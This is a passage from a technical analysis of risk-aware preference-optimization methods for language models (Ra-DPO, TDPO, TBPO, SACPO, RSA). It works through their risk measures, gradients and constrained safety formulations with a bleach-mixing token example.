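so the parameter has to shrink by the factor β when β moves outside. At β = 0.1, a parameter of 5 for rewards becomes 0.5 for log-probability ratios. The formula of Zhang and colleagues leaves it at 5. Their settings are β = 0.1 with μ at 5, 7 and 9, and if their code follows the formula, these correspond to 50, 70 and 90 on the scale of rewards. In the two-token example, the risk ratio is 0.32 with the rescaled parameter and 1.84 without rescaling.

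This is less serious than the sign problem, because every such loss is correct for *some* μ. But the stated μ understates the aversion to bad rewards tenfold, and this factor changes with β. Halving β while holding μ at 5 doubles the aversion on the reward scale from 50 to 100. Someone who varies β to see how the KL penalty affects training would also change the risk aversion without meaning to.

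### DPO belongs to the same family

There is a choice of Φ that makes δ vanish:

Φ(X) = β log(average of exp(X/β)).

This "soft" average has the form of the entropic measure with μ = −1/β. It is translation invariant like the others, but the exponential now magnifies good outcomes instead of bad ones, so the result is at least as high as the mean. In other words, it is risk-seeking. With z drawn from the reference model,

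Φ(βρ(s, z)) = β log(Σ π_ref(z | s) × π_θ(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)) = β log(Σ π_θ(z | s)) = β log 1 = 0.

Every risk ratio is then zero, so δ is zero and the loss equals DPO's. The same derivation therefore gives DPO when Φ is a risk-seeking soft average, TDPO when Φ is the mean, and Ra-DPO when Φ is risk-averse.

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov and others, gives a token-level reading that explains the sense in which DPO is risk-seeking. Values in that reading include a penalty for distance from the reference model, and the soft average is such a value. At each prefix it equals β log Z(s), the highest score that any next-token distribution can reach on "average Q minus β times KL". DPO therefore values a prefix as if the trained model will write the rest, and subtracts the penalty for that model's distance from the reference, while TDPO and Ra-DPO assume that the reference model will write the rest.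 Judged by the reference model's probabilities, DPO gives too much weight to good continuations, but the extra weight is justified because training makes them more frequent.

The grout example shows how the three methods differ. Let β = 1. The response "Mix" followed by "water" has a reward of 1, and the response "Ask" has a reward of 0.5. The table gives u and δ for the optimal policy under each Φ.

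| Φ | Value of "mix the bleach with" | Odds of "Mix" to "Ask" | u | δ | u − δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft average (DPO) | 0.98 | 14.5 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean (TDPO) | 0.58 | 9.7 to 1 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, q = 0.05 (Ra-DPO) | −7.4 | 1 to 300 | −7.88 | −8.38 | 0.5 |

Only the DPO policy maximises the original RLHF objective for whole responses. It scores 0.94 on that objective, while the TDPO policy scores 0.93 and the Ra-DPO policy −1.77. Most of Ra-DPO's shortfall is the KL penalty for turning a model that nearly always opens with "Mix" into one that almost never does. That is a large penalty for the sake of caution, given that all three policies already make "ammonia" extremely rare after "mix the bleach with". The low score doesn't refute Ra-DPO, because someone who wants a risk-averse model has rejected the average as a yardstick. But it does reflect that TDPO and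 Ra-DPO solve different problems from the RLHF one, rather than solving that problem more exactly.

With the entropic measure, DPO, TDPO and Ra-DPO correspond to different values of k in the rule (1/k) log(average of exp(kρ)), where ρ is a log-probability ratio. DPO has k = 1 for any β, and TDPO is the limit as k approaches 0, which is the mean. Ra-DPO with the published settings has k = −5, −7 or −9, so even the mildest setting is five times as far from the mean in k as DPO is, and in the opposite direction.

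This also gives the coefficient α its meaning. The soft average of βρ is always zero, so one can add any multiple of it without changing the loss. Multiplying δ by α therefore has the same effect as replacing Φ with the blend

α × Φ + (1 − α) × soft average.

At α = 0.5, TDPO₂ values a prefix halfway between the mean and DPO's soft value. Ra-DPO₂ at α = 0.3 is 30% risk-averse measure and 70% risk-seeking soft average. With CVaR at q = 0.05 and α = 0.5, "mix the bleach with" is worth −3.2 instead of −7.4, and the odds of "Mix" to "Ask" go from 1 to 300 to about 1 to 4.5. So a stated q or μ says little about the caution of Ra-DPO₂ unless α accompanies it. (The blend describes the loss that α gives without the stop-gradient, which changes the direction of each training step and can lead to a different end point.)

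### Preference data cannot reveal the right Φ

The last column of the table is the same for all three methods. Each optimal policy implies that 62% of annotators would prefer the answer with water, because σ(0.5) = 0.62, even though one policy almost always opens with "Mix" and another almost never does.

The same holds for any reward and any translation-invariant Φ. Working backwards from the end of each response gives the values Q, which give a best policy. For that policy, u − δ equals the difference in reward between any two responses, because the sum telescopes. So every Φ has a policy that reproduces the preferences exactly as well as the reward does. If the model is flexible enough, the lowest loss that training can reach on a given set of pairs is therefore the same for every Φ.

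Φ expresses an attitude to risk over the tokens that a partial response has yet to sample, but annotators see finished responses, in which every token is already settled. Annotators may be very risk-averse and mark down any answer that mentions bleach, but that aversion is part of the reward. Their preferences therefore contain no information about how risk-averse a model should be when sampling its next token.

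Cen and colleagues address a milder case of the same problem, in which the reward can shift by an arbitrary amount for each prompt. They fix the shift by choosing a "calibration policy" and setting its average reward to zero. The shift alone does not change the best policy, though in their method it does affect training, through an extra term that pushes the model towards or away from the calibration policy. A change of Φ also leaves the preferences unchanged, but it changes the best policy, whose odds go from 14.5 to 1 in favour of "Mix" to 300 to 1 against.

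In practice, a network with a limited number of training steps may well reach a lower loss with one Φ than with another, and it may rank new pairs more accurately. That would be a good reason to prefer that Φ, but it would not show that annotators wanted a more cautious model. The designer imposes Φ, and the case for a particular choice has to come from outside the preference data, for instance from the harm rate of the trained model's responses.

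### Comparing tokens instead of whole responses

All of these methods assume that annotators compare total rewards. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that this leaves the best choice at each prefix implicit. Their alternative, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), applies the Bradley-Terry model to single tokens. At step t it compares the t-th token of the preferred response, given the text before it, with the t-th token of the dispreferred response, given the text before *that*:

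P(token of y_w beats token of y_l) = σ(S(s_w, a_w) − S(s_l, a_l)).

The score S is either the action value Q or the advantage A, both risk-neutral and defined under the reference model. These two choices give the variants TBPO-Q and TBPO-A.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the odds that one token beats the other. The formula for the best policy expresses the same odds in terms of the two tokens' log-probability ratios and a correction that depends only on the two prefixes. TBPO trains the policy by ratio matching, which means adjusting it until the odds from this formula match the data. In TBPO-Q, the correction is the ratio of the two values of Z, which a small additional network learns to predict. In TBPO-A, it comes from the difference between the KL divergences at the two prefixes, which the method estimates from the probabilities of the trained and reference policies. The loss is a Bregman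 divergence, which measures the mismatch using a convex function, and different convex functions give different losses.

For one such function the loss is logistic, and the relation to TDPO becomes easy to see. Up to a constant factor, the TBPO-A loss is then the average over steps of

−log σ(A(s_w, a_w) − A(s_l, a_l)), with A(s, a) = βρ(s, a) + β KL(π_ref(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s)).

These are exactly TDPO's advantages. TDPO adds them up over each response and applies log σ once to the difference, whereas TBPO applies log σ at every step and then averages. (For their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose a different convex function with adjustable parameters.)

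Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible model, the minimum of the TBPO loss is the best policy for the token objective. TDPO's loss has the same minimum if the model is flexible and there is enough data to fix the reward of every response, because the reward determines every Q and Q determines the policy. TBPO's advance over TDPO is therefore the training signal it adds at every step, which requires a stronger assumption about the data.

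That assumption is doubtful. Annotators compared whole responses, but TBPO applies their verdict to each pair of tokens. It treats the probability that one response beats another as the product of the probabilities at the individual steps. Take two responses of ten tokens that are equally good at every step. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each a probability of 1/2 of winning. The product gives each 1/1024, so the two probabilities sum to 1/512 instead of 1. The product measures the chance that one response wins ten separate contests in a row, which is not what the annotator reported. The loss also stops at the end of the shorter response. If the longer one gives sound advice for two paragraphs and recommends ammonia only after the point where the shorter one ended, that recommendation contributes nothing to training. Nguyen and colleagues concede that better local decisions are not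 always enough and call their method a surrogate.

The surrogate seems to work well. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were trained with each method and tested on six public benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. With Mistral 7B, the average score was 60.95 for TBPO-Q and 58.41 for TDPO. With Llama 3 8B, it was 70.50 for TBPO-A and 67.91 for TDPO. The two TBPO variants scored within 0.3 points of each other on both models, so how the correction is estimated appears to matter little.

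TBPO does not require the mean. In TBPO-A, one could replace the KL divergence at each prefix with a risk ratio. Token comparisons could in principle reveal something about Φ, because the value of the prefix does not cancel in a telescoping sum. In the grout example, the advantages of "Mix" and "water" are 0.008 and 0.42 under the mean, but 0 and 8.4 under CVaR at q = 0.05. An annotator asked which token was the better move, each in its own place, should pick "water" about 60% of the time under the mean and nearly always under CVaR. But learning about Φ this way would require annotators to compare tokens, and the labels that TBPO uses at each step come only from the judgment of the whole response.

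## What the sequential risk ratio penalises, and how it is computed

The sequential risk ratio adds up one number per position in a response, so a single position is enough to see what it measures. Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens and that the two models give them these probabilities after some prefix:

| Token | π_ref | π_θ | X = log(π_ref/π_θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.194 |
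| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.357 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.303 |

Training has made A more likely and B less likely, and it has almost removed C. The last column, X, is the token's *suppression*, defined as minus the log-probability ratio ρ from the previous section. It is positive if training has lowered the token's probability and negative if training has raised it. The risk ratio at this position summarises the three suppressions, weighted by how often the reference model picks each token.

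With the mean as the summary, the result is the KL divergence of TDPO:

0.70 × (−0.194) + 0.20 × 0.357 + 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.166.

CVaR at q = 0.2 averages over the 20% of the reference model's draws with the highest suppression. Tokens B and C each make up half of that 20%, so the risk ratio is (0.1 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 0.357) / 0.2 = 1.330, eight times the KL divergence. At any q up to 0.1, the tail contains only C and the ratio is 2.303.

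The entropic measure in its upward form is (1/μ) log(average of exp(μX)). The exponentials of the three suppressions are 0.824, 1.429 and 10, which average 1.862, so at μ = 1 the risk ratio is log 1.862 = 0.622.

With the sign error described in the previous section, CVaR would average the lowest 20% of draws, which are all token A, and give −0.194. This number cannot measure drift, because it is negative even though the models differ. The upper-tail average is never below the mean, and the mean is a KL divergence, so the upper-tail average is zero only if the two models agree on every token.

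### Forgotten tokens and new ones

The upper tail holds tokens that the reference model uses but the trained model has suppressed. A harmful token that training has made more likely is in the lower tail. Two changes of equal size show how much this matters. In the first, a token's probability falls from 10% to 0.1% and all others grow in proportion. In the second, a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 10% and all others shrink in proportion.

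| Change | KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | Upper-tail CVaR, q = 0.05 | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 0.1% | 0.367 | 4.605 | 0.100 |
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.367 |

The KL divergence in TDPO already penalises the lost token more than the new one, and CVaR increases this asymmetry twelvefold. It raises the penalty for the lost token from 0.367 to 4.605 but leaves the penalty for the new token almost unchanged. The new token affects the risk ratio only through the probability it takes from other tokens, so the ratio is 0.104 whether the new token is a harmless synonym or the first word of a recipe for poison.

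So the term guards against forgetting, which can help with safety when the model is forgetting a safe habit. If the reference model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and the trained model only 50% of the time, the refusal has a suppression of 0.64, which the term registers. But if the reference model is the dangerous one, the term penalises making it safer. In the grout example, training should cut the probability of "ammonia" from 2% to 0.02%, yet at q = 0.02 this cut produces a risk ratio of 4.605.

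Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for harmful content moderation or toxicity detection, because its goal is to keep drift from impairing the model's reasoning and decisions. They also argue that staying close to a reference model is worthwhile even if that model is not entirely safe, since a safe but incoherent answer is of little use. That argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it supports fidelity to the reference model rather than safety.

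The term also measures drift only after prefixes that occur in the preference data, because training computes it along the two recorded responses of each pair and never samples a response from the trained model. If the trained model begins a response in a way that doesn't appear in the data, the risk ratio doesn't measure drift in the tokens that follow.

### A sum of Rényi divergences

For the entropic measure, the risk ratio is a known quantity. The Rényi divergence of order a between distributions p and q is

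D_a(p ‖ q) = (1/(a − 1)) log Σ p^a q^(1−a).

It is a family of distances of which the KL divergence is the member at order 1, as a limit. Write out the upward entropic measure of the suppression:

(1/μ) log Σ π_ref (π_ref/π_θ)^μ = (1/μ) log Σ π_ref^(1+μ) π_θ^(−μ).

With a = 1 + μ, this is D_a(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the Rényi divergence of order 1 + μ from the reference model to the trained one. The sequential risk ratio is therefore the sum of these divergences over the prefixes of the response. Here μ applies to log-probability ratios. If it applied to rewards instead, the order would be 1 + βμ.

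| Order | Case | Value in the three-token example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | DPO | 0 |
| 1 | TDPO | 0.166 |
| 1.5 | μ = 5 on rewards, β = 0.1 | 0.349 |
| 2 | μ = 1 | 0.622 |
| 6 | μ = 5 | 1.842 |
| 10 | μ = 9 | 2.047 |
| ∞ | highest suppression alone | 2.303 |

The Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so raising μ never lowers the risk ratio for the same pair of models. The largest possible value is the suppression of the most suppressed token, and CVaR gives the same value when q is small enough.

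At intermediate settings, the two measures treat rare tokens very differently. Suppose the reference model picks a token once in a million draws, and training makes it about 150 times rarer (a suppression of 5) while leaving all other tokens practically unchanged. The KL divergence is then about 0.000005 and CVaR at q = 0.01 is 0.0005, but the entropic measure at μ = 5 is 2.24. A vocabulary contains thousands of such tokens at nearly every position, most of them nonsense in context, and nothing in training keeps their tiny probabilities steady. At the published values of μ, the entropic version may therefore respond largely to noise. CVaR is safer because it caps a token's weight at its reference probability divided by q.

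### The gradient

Training follows the gradient of the loss, −log σ(u − δ). The derivative of −log σ(h) is −σ(−h), so

gradient of the loss = −σ(−u + δ) × (gradient of u − gradient of δ).

Zeng and colleagues give this formula for TDPO. Equation 16 in both versions of the Ra-DPO paper omits the sigmoid and uses (−u + δ) as the weight. Taken literally, that would be the gradient of (u − δ)²/2, a loss that pulls u − δ towards zero. Since u and δ are both zero at the start, training would never begin. The paper's pseudocode differentiates log σ correctly, so this is most likely a slip in the text that had no effect on the experiments.

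To see what δ adds, one has to know how the risk ratio reacts to a small change in the model. A network outputs a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Raising the logit of token j by a small ε raises log π_θ(j) by ε(1 − π_θ(j)) and lowers the log-probability of every other token by επ_θ(j). Let w(z) be the rate at which the risk ratio rises with the suppression of token z. These weights add up to 1, because Φ is translation invariant: if every suppression rises by 0.01, so does the risk ratio. Putting the two facts together, the risk ratio changes by

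ε × (π_θ(j) − w(j)).

Training that lowers the risk ratio therefore raises tokens with w above π_θ and lowers the rest. It pulls the trained model towards the distribution w, which depends on the risk measure:

| Φ | w(A) | w(B) | w(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| CVaR, q = 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CVaR, q = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropic, μ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

For the mean, w is the reference model's distribution. For CVaR, w is that distribution restricted to the tail and scaled up by 1/q, so it pulls directly on only a few tokens. The others move only because probabilities must add up to 1. The entropic measure gives every token some weight, but at μ = 5 token C has more than 99.9% of it. At the published settings, the risk penalty at one position can therefore depend almost entirely on a single token out of some 50,000, and a different token may take over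 at the next training step. This makes the signal noisier than that of TDPO's KL term, which spreads its pull over all the tokens the reference model is likely to produce.

### Why Ra-DPO₁ rewards drift on the preferred response

The word "penalises" fits only half of the loss. Regrouping u − δ by response gives

u − δ = β(log-probability ratio of y_w + SeqRR of y_w) − β(log-probability ratio of y_l + SeqRR of y_l).

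Drift along the dispreferred response raises the loss, but drift along the preferred response lowers it. Suppose the preferred response contains token A at the position above, and the trained model's probabilities are (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) instead of those in the table. Training has then moved probability from C to B and left A unchanged. This shift does not affect the DPO loss, but it raises the argument of the sigmoid by 0.156β in TDPO₁ and by 1.151β in Ra-DPO₁ with CVaR at q = 0.2. Raising A's own log-ratio can add at most β log(1/0.70) = 0.357β, while the amount added by suppressing C has no upper limit.

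The same is true of the logits. Each entry below is the push on a logit from one position where the preferred response has token A, with the common factor βσ(−u + δ) left out.

| Method | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.15 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| TDPO₁ | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Ra-DPO₁, CVaR, q = 0.2 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Ra-DPO₁, entropic, μ = 1 | 0.69 | −0.15 | −0.54 |

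DPO pushes the written token by 1 − π_θ and every other token by −π_θ. Adding the gradient of the risk ratio, π_θ − w, replaces π_θ with w. DPO's push fades as the trained model becomes certain of A, but Ra-DPO₁'s does not, because w still gives weight to the alternatives. Only the common factor can stop it.

Zeng and colleagues explain the effect in TDPO₁ by calling the average over the reference model's tokens a baseline. The loss widens the gap between the preferred token and this baseline, which it can do by raising the first or lowering the second. Ra-DPO₁ replaces the average with a bad-case value, which is much easier to lower.

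This credit is partly a defect, but it is also how the theory makes a model cautious. In the grout example with CVaR at q = 0.05 and β = 1, the answer "Mix … water" gets a credit of 8.38 because the optimal policy has suppressed "ammonia" after "mix the bleach with". To bring the predicted preference back to 62%, u has to fall to −7.88, so the model must rarely open with "Mix". The credit produces caution only if training balances it in this way, which takes enough data with preferences in both directions. If the data contain a single verdict on each pair, nothing stops the credit from growing.

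The term does restrain drift on the dispreferred response, but it also weakens the push against bad tokens. Suppose that the dispreferred response contains token C and that the two responses diverge before it. DPO pushes C down with a force of 0.99. Ra-DPO₁ with CVaR pushes it down with a force of 0.50 at q = 0.2 and does not push it at all at q = 0.05. At q = 0.05, C is the whole tail, so suppressing it further raises the risk ratio by as much as it lowers the log-probability ratio. The strictest settings therefore stop the model learning from a bad token once that token becomes the most suppressed one at its position, provided that the reference model gives it a probability of at least q.

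### What the stop-gradient and α change

Ra-DPO₂, like TDPO₂, subtracts αδ₂ from u instead of δ. With risk ratios in place of KL divergences,

δ₂ = β SeqRR(x, y_l) − sg(β SeqRR(x, y_w)).

Here sg is the stop-gradient. Drift along the preferred response still lowers the loss, but it is treated as a constant, so training no longer pushes the model to increase it. At every position of the preferred response after the two responses diverge, Ra-DPO₂ pushes in the same direction as DPO. Zeng and colleagues say they made the change for stability, not to speed up training, and Zhang and colleagues give the same reason.

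The constant still affects the pair's weight, σ(−u + αδ₂), so the model learns less from a pair the more it has drifted along the preferred response. Because part of the loss has no gradient, the updates no longer descend any fixed function, and the reported loss can rise even though every step follows the update rule.

The coefficient α scales the remaining part, the restraint on the dispreferred response. For a dispreferred token that fills the tail by itself, such as C at q = 0.05, the push against it is 1 − α times that of DPO. The published range of α, 0.3 to 0.9, therefore keeps between 70% and 10% of DPO's push. If α were above 1, the push would change sign and training would *raise* the dispreferred token's probability. The KL term of TDPO₂ is weaker, but it can have the same effect with α = 5. For example, it raises the probability of a dispreferred token that has a probability of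 0.5 under the reference model and 0.3 under the trained one. This probably contributed to the difficulty Zeng and colleagues had in optimising the reward at high α.

The two versions also differ where the responses share a prefix. The risk ratio depends only on the text so far, so in Ra-DPO₁ it cancels at every shared prefix, including the one just before the first different token. If two answers differ only in their last token, with one ending in "mix the bleach with water" and the other in "mix the bleach with ammonia", Ra-DPO₁ has exactly the same loss and gradient as DPO. In Ra-DPO₂ the values also cancel, but the gradients do not, because the stop-gradient removes only one of them. With α = 0.5 and q = 0.02, once "ammonia" has become the most suppressed token, the risk term makes Ra-DPO₂ push this dangerous token down only about half as hard as DPO does.

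### From two models to one loss

The pseudocode of Zhang and colleagues follows that of Zeng and colleagues line by line, except that it computes the sequential risk ratio instead of the sequential KL divergence. It does not show how to compute that ratio. The following procedure comes from putting the risk measure into the PyTorch code that Zeng and colleagues published for their loss.

1. Take a batch of preference pairs, join each response to its prompt, and run every text once through the trained model and once through the reference model. One pass yields the full next-token distribution at every position, so there is no need to generate any text.
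2. Look up the log-probabilities of the tokens that the responses actually contain. Their differences between the two models, added up and multiplied by β, give u.
3. At each position of a response, compute the suppression of every token in the vocabulary.
4. Reduce these numbers to one risk ratio. For the mean, weight them by π_ref and add. For the entropic measure, add μX to log π_ref, take the log of the sum of exponentials, and divide by μ. For CVaR, sort the tokens from the highest suppression down, collect reference probability until the total reaches q, count only as much of the last token as fits, and divide the weighted sum by q.
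5. Add up the risk ratios over the positions of each response. This gives SeqRR for y_w and for y_l.
6. Form δ for Ra-DPO₁, or αδ₂ with the stop-gradient for Ra-DPO₂.
7. Average −log σ(u − δ), or −log σ(u − αδ₂), over the batch and update the trained model. The reference model stays fixed.

Step 4 can use a threshold instead of the sorting result. If η is the suppression of the last token that fits into the tail, CVaR is η plus 1/q times the average excess over η. In the three-token example at q = 0.2, η is 0.357 and CVaR is 0.357 + 0.1 × (2.303 − 0.357) / 0.2 = 1.330, as before. The gradient has to flow through η as well. Treating η as a constant removes token B's weight of 0.5, so the weights no longer add up to 1.

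CVaR has another problem at the first training step. Training starts with π_θ = π_ref, so every suppression is zero and all tokens in the vocabulary tie for the tail. The mean and the entropic measure have zero gradient at this point, but CVaR is not differentiable there, and a program that sorts the tokens will pick the tail by vocabulary order or rounding errors. The first updates may therefore contain an arbitrary component, which the threshold formula avoids if η is held constant. A small learning rate limits this effect; Zhang and colleagues used 0.000005.

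### Memory and length

The risk ratio requires each model's whole distribution at every position, whereas DPO requires only one number. Zhang and colleagues cut texts off at 512 tokens. For GPT-2, one of the models they trained, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a text of that length produces a table of 25.7 million numbers, or about 103 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Each preference pair requires four such tables, since there are two texts and two models. Sorting a table adds a table of sort indices, which takes twice as much space in PyTorch. This was manageable on the four 40-gigabyte graphics processors that Zhang and colleagues used. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and responses of 8,000 tokens, a single table would take about 4 gigabytes. DPO also computes these tables, but the reference model's can be discarded once the values for the text's own tokens have been looked up. Processing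 the positions in blocks would reduce the risk ratio's peak memory use but require some recomputation.

Length also affects the loss. The log-probability ratios in u can be positive or negative and partly cancel, but risk ratios are never negative, so their sum grows with every token. Suppose the risk ratio is 0.02 at each position, the preferred response has 100 tokens and the dispreferred one has 400. The sequential risk ratios are 2 and 8, and at β = 0.1 the pair has δ = 0.6. If u is 0.5, the loss is 0.744. With the lengths swapped, δ is −0.6 and the loss is 0.287, although the drift per token is the same. Training therefore weights pairs with a long dispreferred response more heavily. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this imbalance, but the loss would no longer follow from the derivation, which needs the sum for its terms to telescope.

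### What 0.95 and 5 mean

Zhang and colleagues report their settings as μ = 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for CVaR and μ = 5, 7 and 9 for the entropic measure. The main text calls μ a "risk control parameter" and does not say how it enters either formula. The appendix has the formulas but uses other letters, including β for the strength of aversion in the entropic measure, although β elsewhere is the price of drift. Several readings are possible, and they give very different risk ratios for the three-token example, where the KL divergence is 0.166:

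| Setting | Reading | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, 0.95 to 0.99 | upper tail, worst 5% to 1% | 2.303 |
| CVaR, 0.95 to 0.99 | upper tail, q = 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.185 to 0.169 |
| CVaR, 0.95 to 0.99 | lower tail, lowest 5% to 1% | −0.194 |
| Entropic, 5 to 9 | upward, μ acts on log-ratios | 1.842 to 2.047 |
| Entropic, 5 to 9 | upward, μ multiplied by β = 0.1 | 0.349 to 0.562 |
| Entropic, 5 to 9 | appendix formula as printed | 0.126 to 0.155 |

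For CVaR, the reading in the top row is the most likely, because it matches the appendix formula.

The code would show which tail the method uses and what μ means, but the public repository could not be opened. Zhang and colleagues give its address in the abstract of their May 2025 version, and the NeurIPS version refers to supplemental material. The same group's follow-up, *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), does not settle either point. It again requires a concave risk measure, but introduces it as a measure of cost, for which risk aversion calls for a convex one. Its formula for the advantage contains an auxiliary variable η, which suggests the threshold form of CVaR but does not show which tail is meant.

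The bottom row of the table, which applies the appendix's entropic formula as printed, would reverse what the term penalises. The formula is (1/μ) log(average of exp(−μX)), which equals (1 − 1/μ) times the Rényi divergence of order μ from the *trained* model to the reference model. At μ = 5, the penalty would be 3.22 for the token that rises from 0.1% to 10% and only 0.08 for the one that falls from 10% to 0.1%. This loss doesn't follow from the derivation, but it would restrain new tokens, including harmful ones. If the code follows the appendix for both measures, the CVaR runs and the entropic runs restrained opposite kinds of drift under the same name.

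## Adding a separate cost for harm: Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

So far, the grout example has used a single reward for both harm and usefulness. "Ammonia" got −20 because the mixture is poisonous, and "water" scored higher than "Ask" because a direct answer is more useful. A preference label records only which answer the annotator preferred overall. If annotators reject a poisonous answer as often as an unreadable one, both get the same reward, and a risk measure on that reward treats them alike. A stricter Φ therefore makes the model more cautious about anything annotators dislike, whether or not it is harmful.

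Zhang and colleagues address this in Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), their December 2025 follow-up to Ra-DPO. They train on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with about 27,000 response pairs for training and 3,000 for testing. Each pair has two labels, one for the more helpful response and one for the less harmful. A response with detailed instructions for building a weapon can be labeled both more helpful and more harmful than the other. The helpfulness labels represent a reward r and the harmlessness labels a cost c. RSA aims to raise r while keeping c below a limit d.

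A decision process with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, introduced it to language model training, and *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses it to steer a trained model as it generates text. Separating the two goals lets a developer change the limit without collecting new labels, whereas a single label has the annotators' trade-off built in. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) claims that the separation avoids the trade-offs inherent in a single reward, which seems too strong, since the limit also trades helpfulness against harm.

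### Why two rounds of training are enough

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a reinforcement learning procedure that adjusts the language model and the weight on cost together. RSA builds on a simpler method, SACPO, which Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, proposed. It trains for helpfulness first, then trains the resulting model again for safety. Wachi and colleagues use a safety score that should be high. With c as minus that score, their problem is to maximise

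average of r − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), subject to: average of c ≤ d.

A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns the limit into a price per unit of cost. For a given λ, the objective is the ordinary RLHF one with r − λc as the reward, so its solution is

π_best = π_ref exp((r − λc)/β) / Z.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The factor π_ref exp(r/β) is, up to a constant for each prompt, the model π_r that training on helpfulness alone would give. Therefore

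π_best = π_r exp(−λc/β) / Y,

where Y again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is DPO's formula with π_r as the reference model, −c as the reward and β/λ as the price of drift. A second round of DPO on the harmlessness labels, with those substitutions, leads to the constrained optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives "ammonia" a 2% probability after "mix the bleach with". Someone who ignores safety scores the helpfulness of "ammonia" as 2, as the stronger cleaner, and that of "water" as 1. The cost is 1 for "ammonia" and 0 for "water", and β = 1. The helpfulness round raises the probability of "ammonia" to 5.3%. If the limit allows one poisonous answer in a thousand, λ has to be 4.01, and the second round, at β/λ = 0.25, lowers the probability to 0.1%.

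The argument only works if the penalty is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), because other divergences do not produce an exponential that splits in this way. It also implies that the order of the two rounds does not matter. Wachi and colleagues tested this and mostly got models of comparable quality in either order, but there was a clear gap when they trained for safety first and set β/λ to 0.01. They suspect that imperfect optimisation or the network's limited flexibility caused the gap.

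The other condition, Slater's, is that some policy must stay strictly below the limit. It ensures that for some multiplier λ, the solution to the unconstrained problem also solves the constrained one, and it puts an upper bound on that λ. A policy that refuses anything doubtful is normally enough to satisfy it. In the example, always choosing "water" stays 0.001 below the limit, so the paper's formula gives an upper bound of 5.0 on λ, not far above the true value of 4.01.

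SACPO has no step that finds this λ. Wachi and colleagues set β to 0.1 when training for helpfulness first and tried a range of values for β/λ. They prove a bound on how far the trained model can exceed the limit, but the bound grows exponentially with the errors in the estimated reward, cost and multiplier. At β = 0.1, a combined error of 0.5 contributes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the bound guarantees little in practice.

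### The two updates in RSA

RSA moves this scheme to the level of tokens. Zhang and colleagues use Ra-DPO's value recursion twice, working back once from the reward r of the finished response to get Q^r and V^r, and once from its cost c to get Q^c and V^c. As in Ra-DPO, the recursion as written applies Φ to a next state that is already certain, so Φ has no effect there. The paper gives the advantage in three forms. In the main text it is Q minus an expression with an auxiliary variable, in the proof of the first update it is Q minus plain V, and in the proof of the loss it is Q minus Φ of Q over a random draw of the next token. Only the last form brings risk aversion into training.

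The first update is Ra-DPO on helpfulness, so its solution is

π_r(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) exp(Q^r(s, z)/β) / Z(s).

Zhang and colleagues do not give a separate loss for this step, but the Ra-DPO loss on helpfulness labels follows from it. This loss guards against *unhelpful* continuations. In the example, "ammonia" is the more helpful token, so the lower tail of the reward contains only "water", and Φ does not guard against the poison.

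The second update maximises

average of (A^r − λA^c) − (1 + λ)β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

SACPO's version has β where this one has (1 + λ)β, because Zhang and colleagues also include the KL divergence in the limit, as a margin for the error in predicting the new model's cost from the old model's values. The multiplier λ therefore penalizes drift a second time.

That change breaks the two-step argument. The exact solution is

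π_best(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) exp((Q^r(s, z) − λQ^c(s, z)) / ((1 + λ)β)),

where ∝ leaves out the normalising constant. Here Q^r is divided by (1 + λ)β, but in π_r it is divided by β alone, so π_r is not a factor of the solution. The theorem in the paper (Theorem IV.6) nonetheless gives

π_best(z | s) ∝ π_r(z | s) exp(Q^c(s, z)/β′), with β′ = (1 + λ)β/λ.

The last lines of its proof replace one temperature with the other and drop the minus sign in front of the cost. The table shows the effect on the next token after "mix the bleach with", for β = 1 and λ = 4. Only one token remains to be chosen, so Q^r and Q^c are that token's helpfulness and cost, and the choice of Φ does not matter.

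| Model | Probability of "ammonia" |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% |
| After training for helpfulness | 5.3% |
| SACPO's solution | 0.1% |
| RSA's objective, solved exactly | 1.1% |
| RSA's theorem with the minus sign restored | 2.4% |
| RSA's theorem as printed | 11% |

The sign error is harmless in training, for a reason given below, but the temperature error is a real gap. The second step should start from a blend proportional to π_ref^(λ/(1+λ)) × π_r^(1/(1+λ)). At λ = 4, this blend gives the original reference model's log-probabilities four fifths of the weight. Running the first step at (1 + λ)β would also work, but it requires choosing λ before training. The simplest repair is to take the KL divergence out of the limit, as in SACPO.

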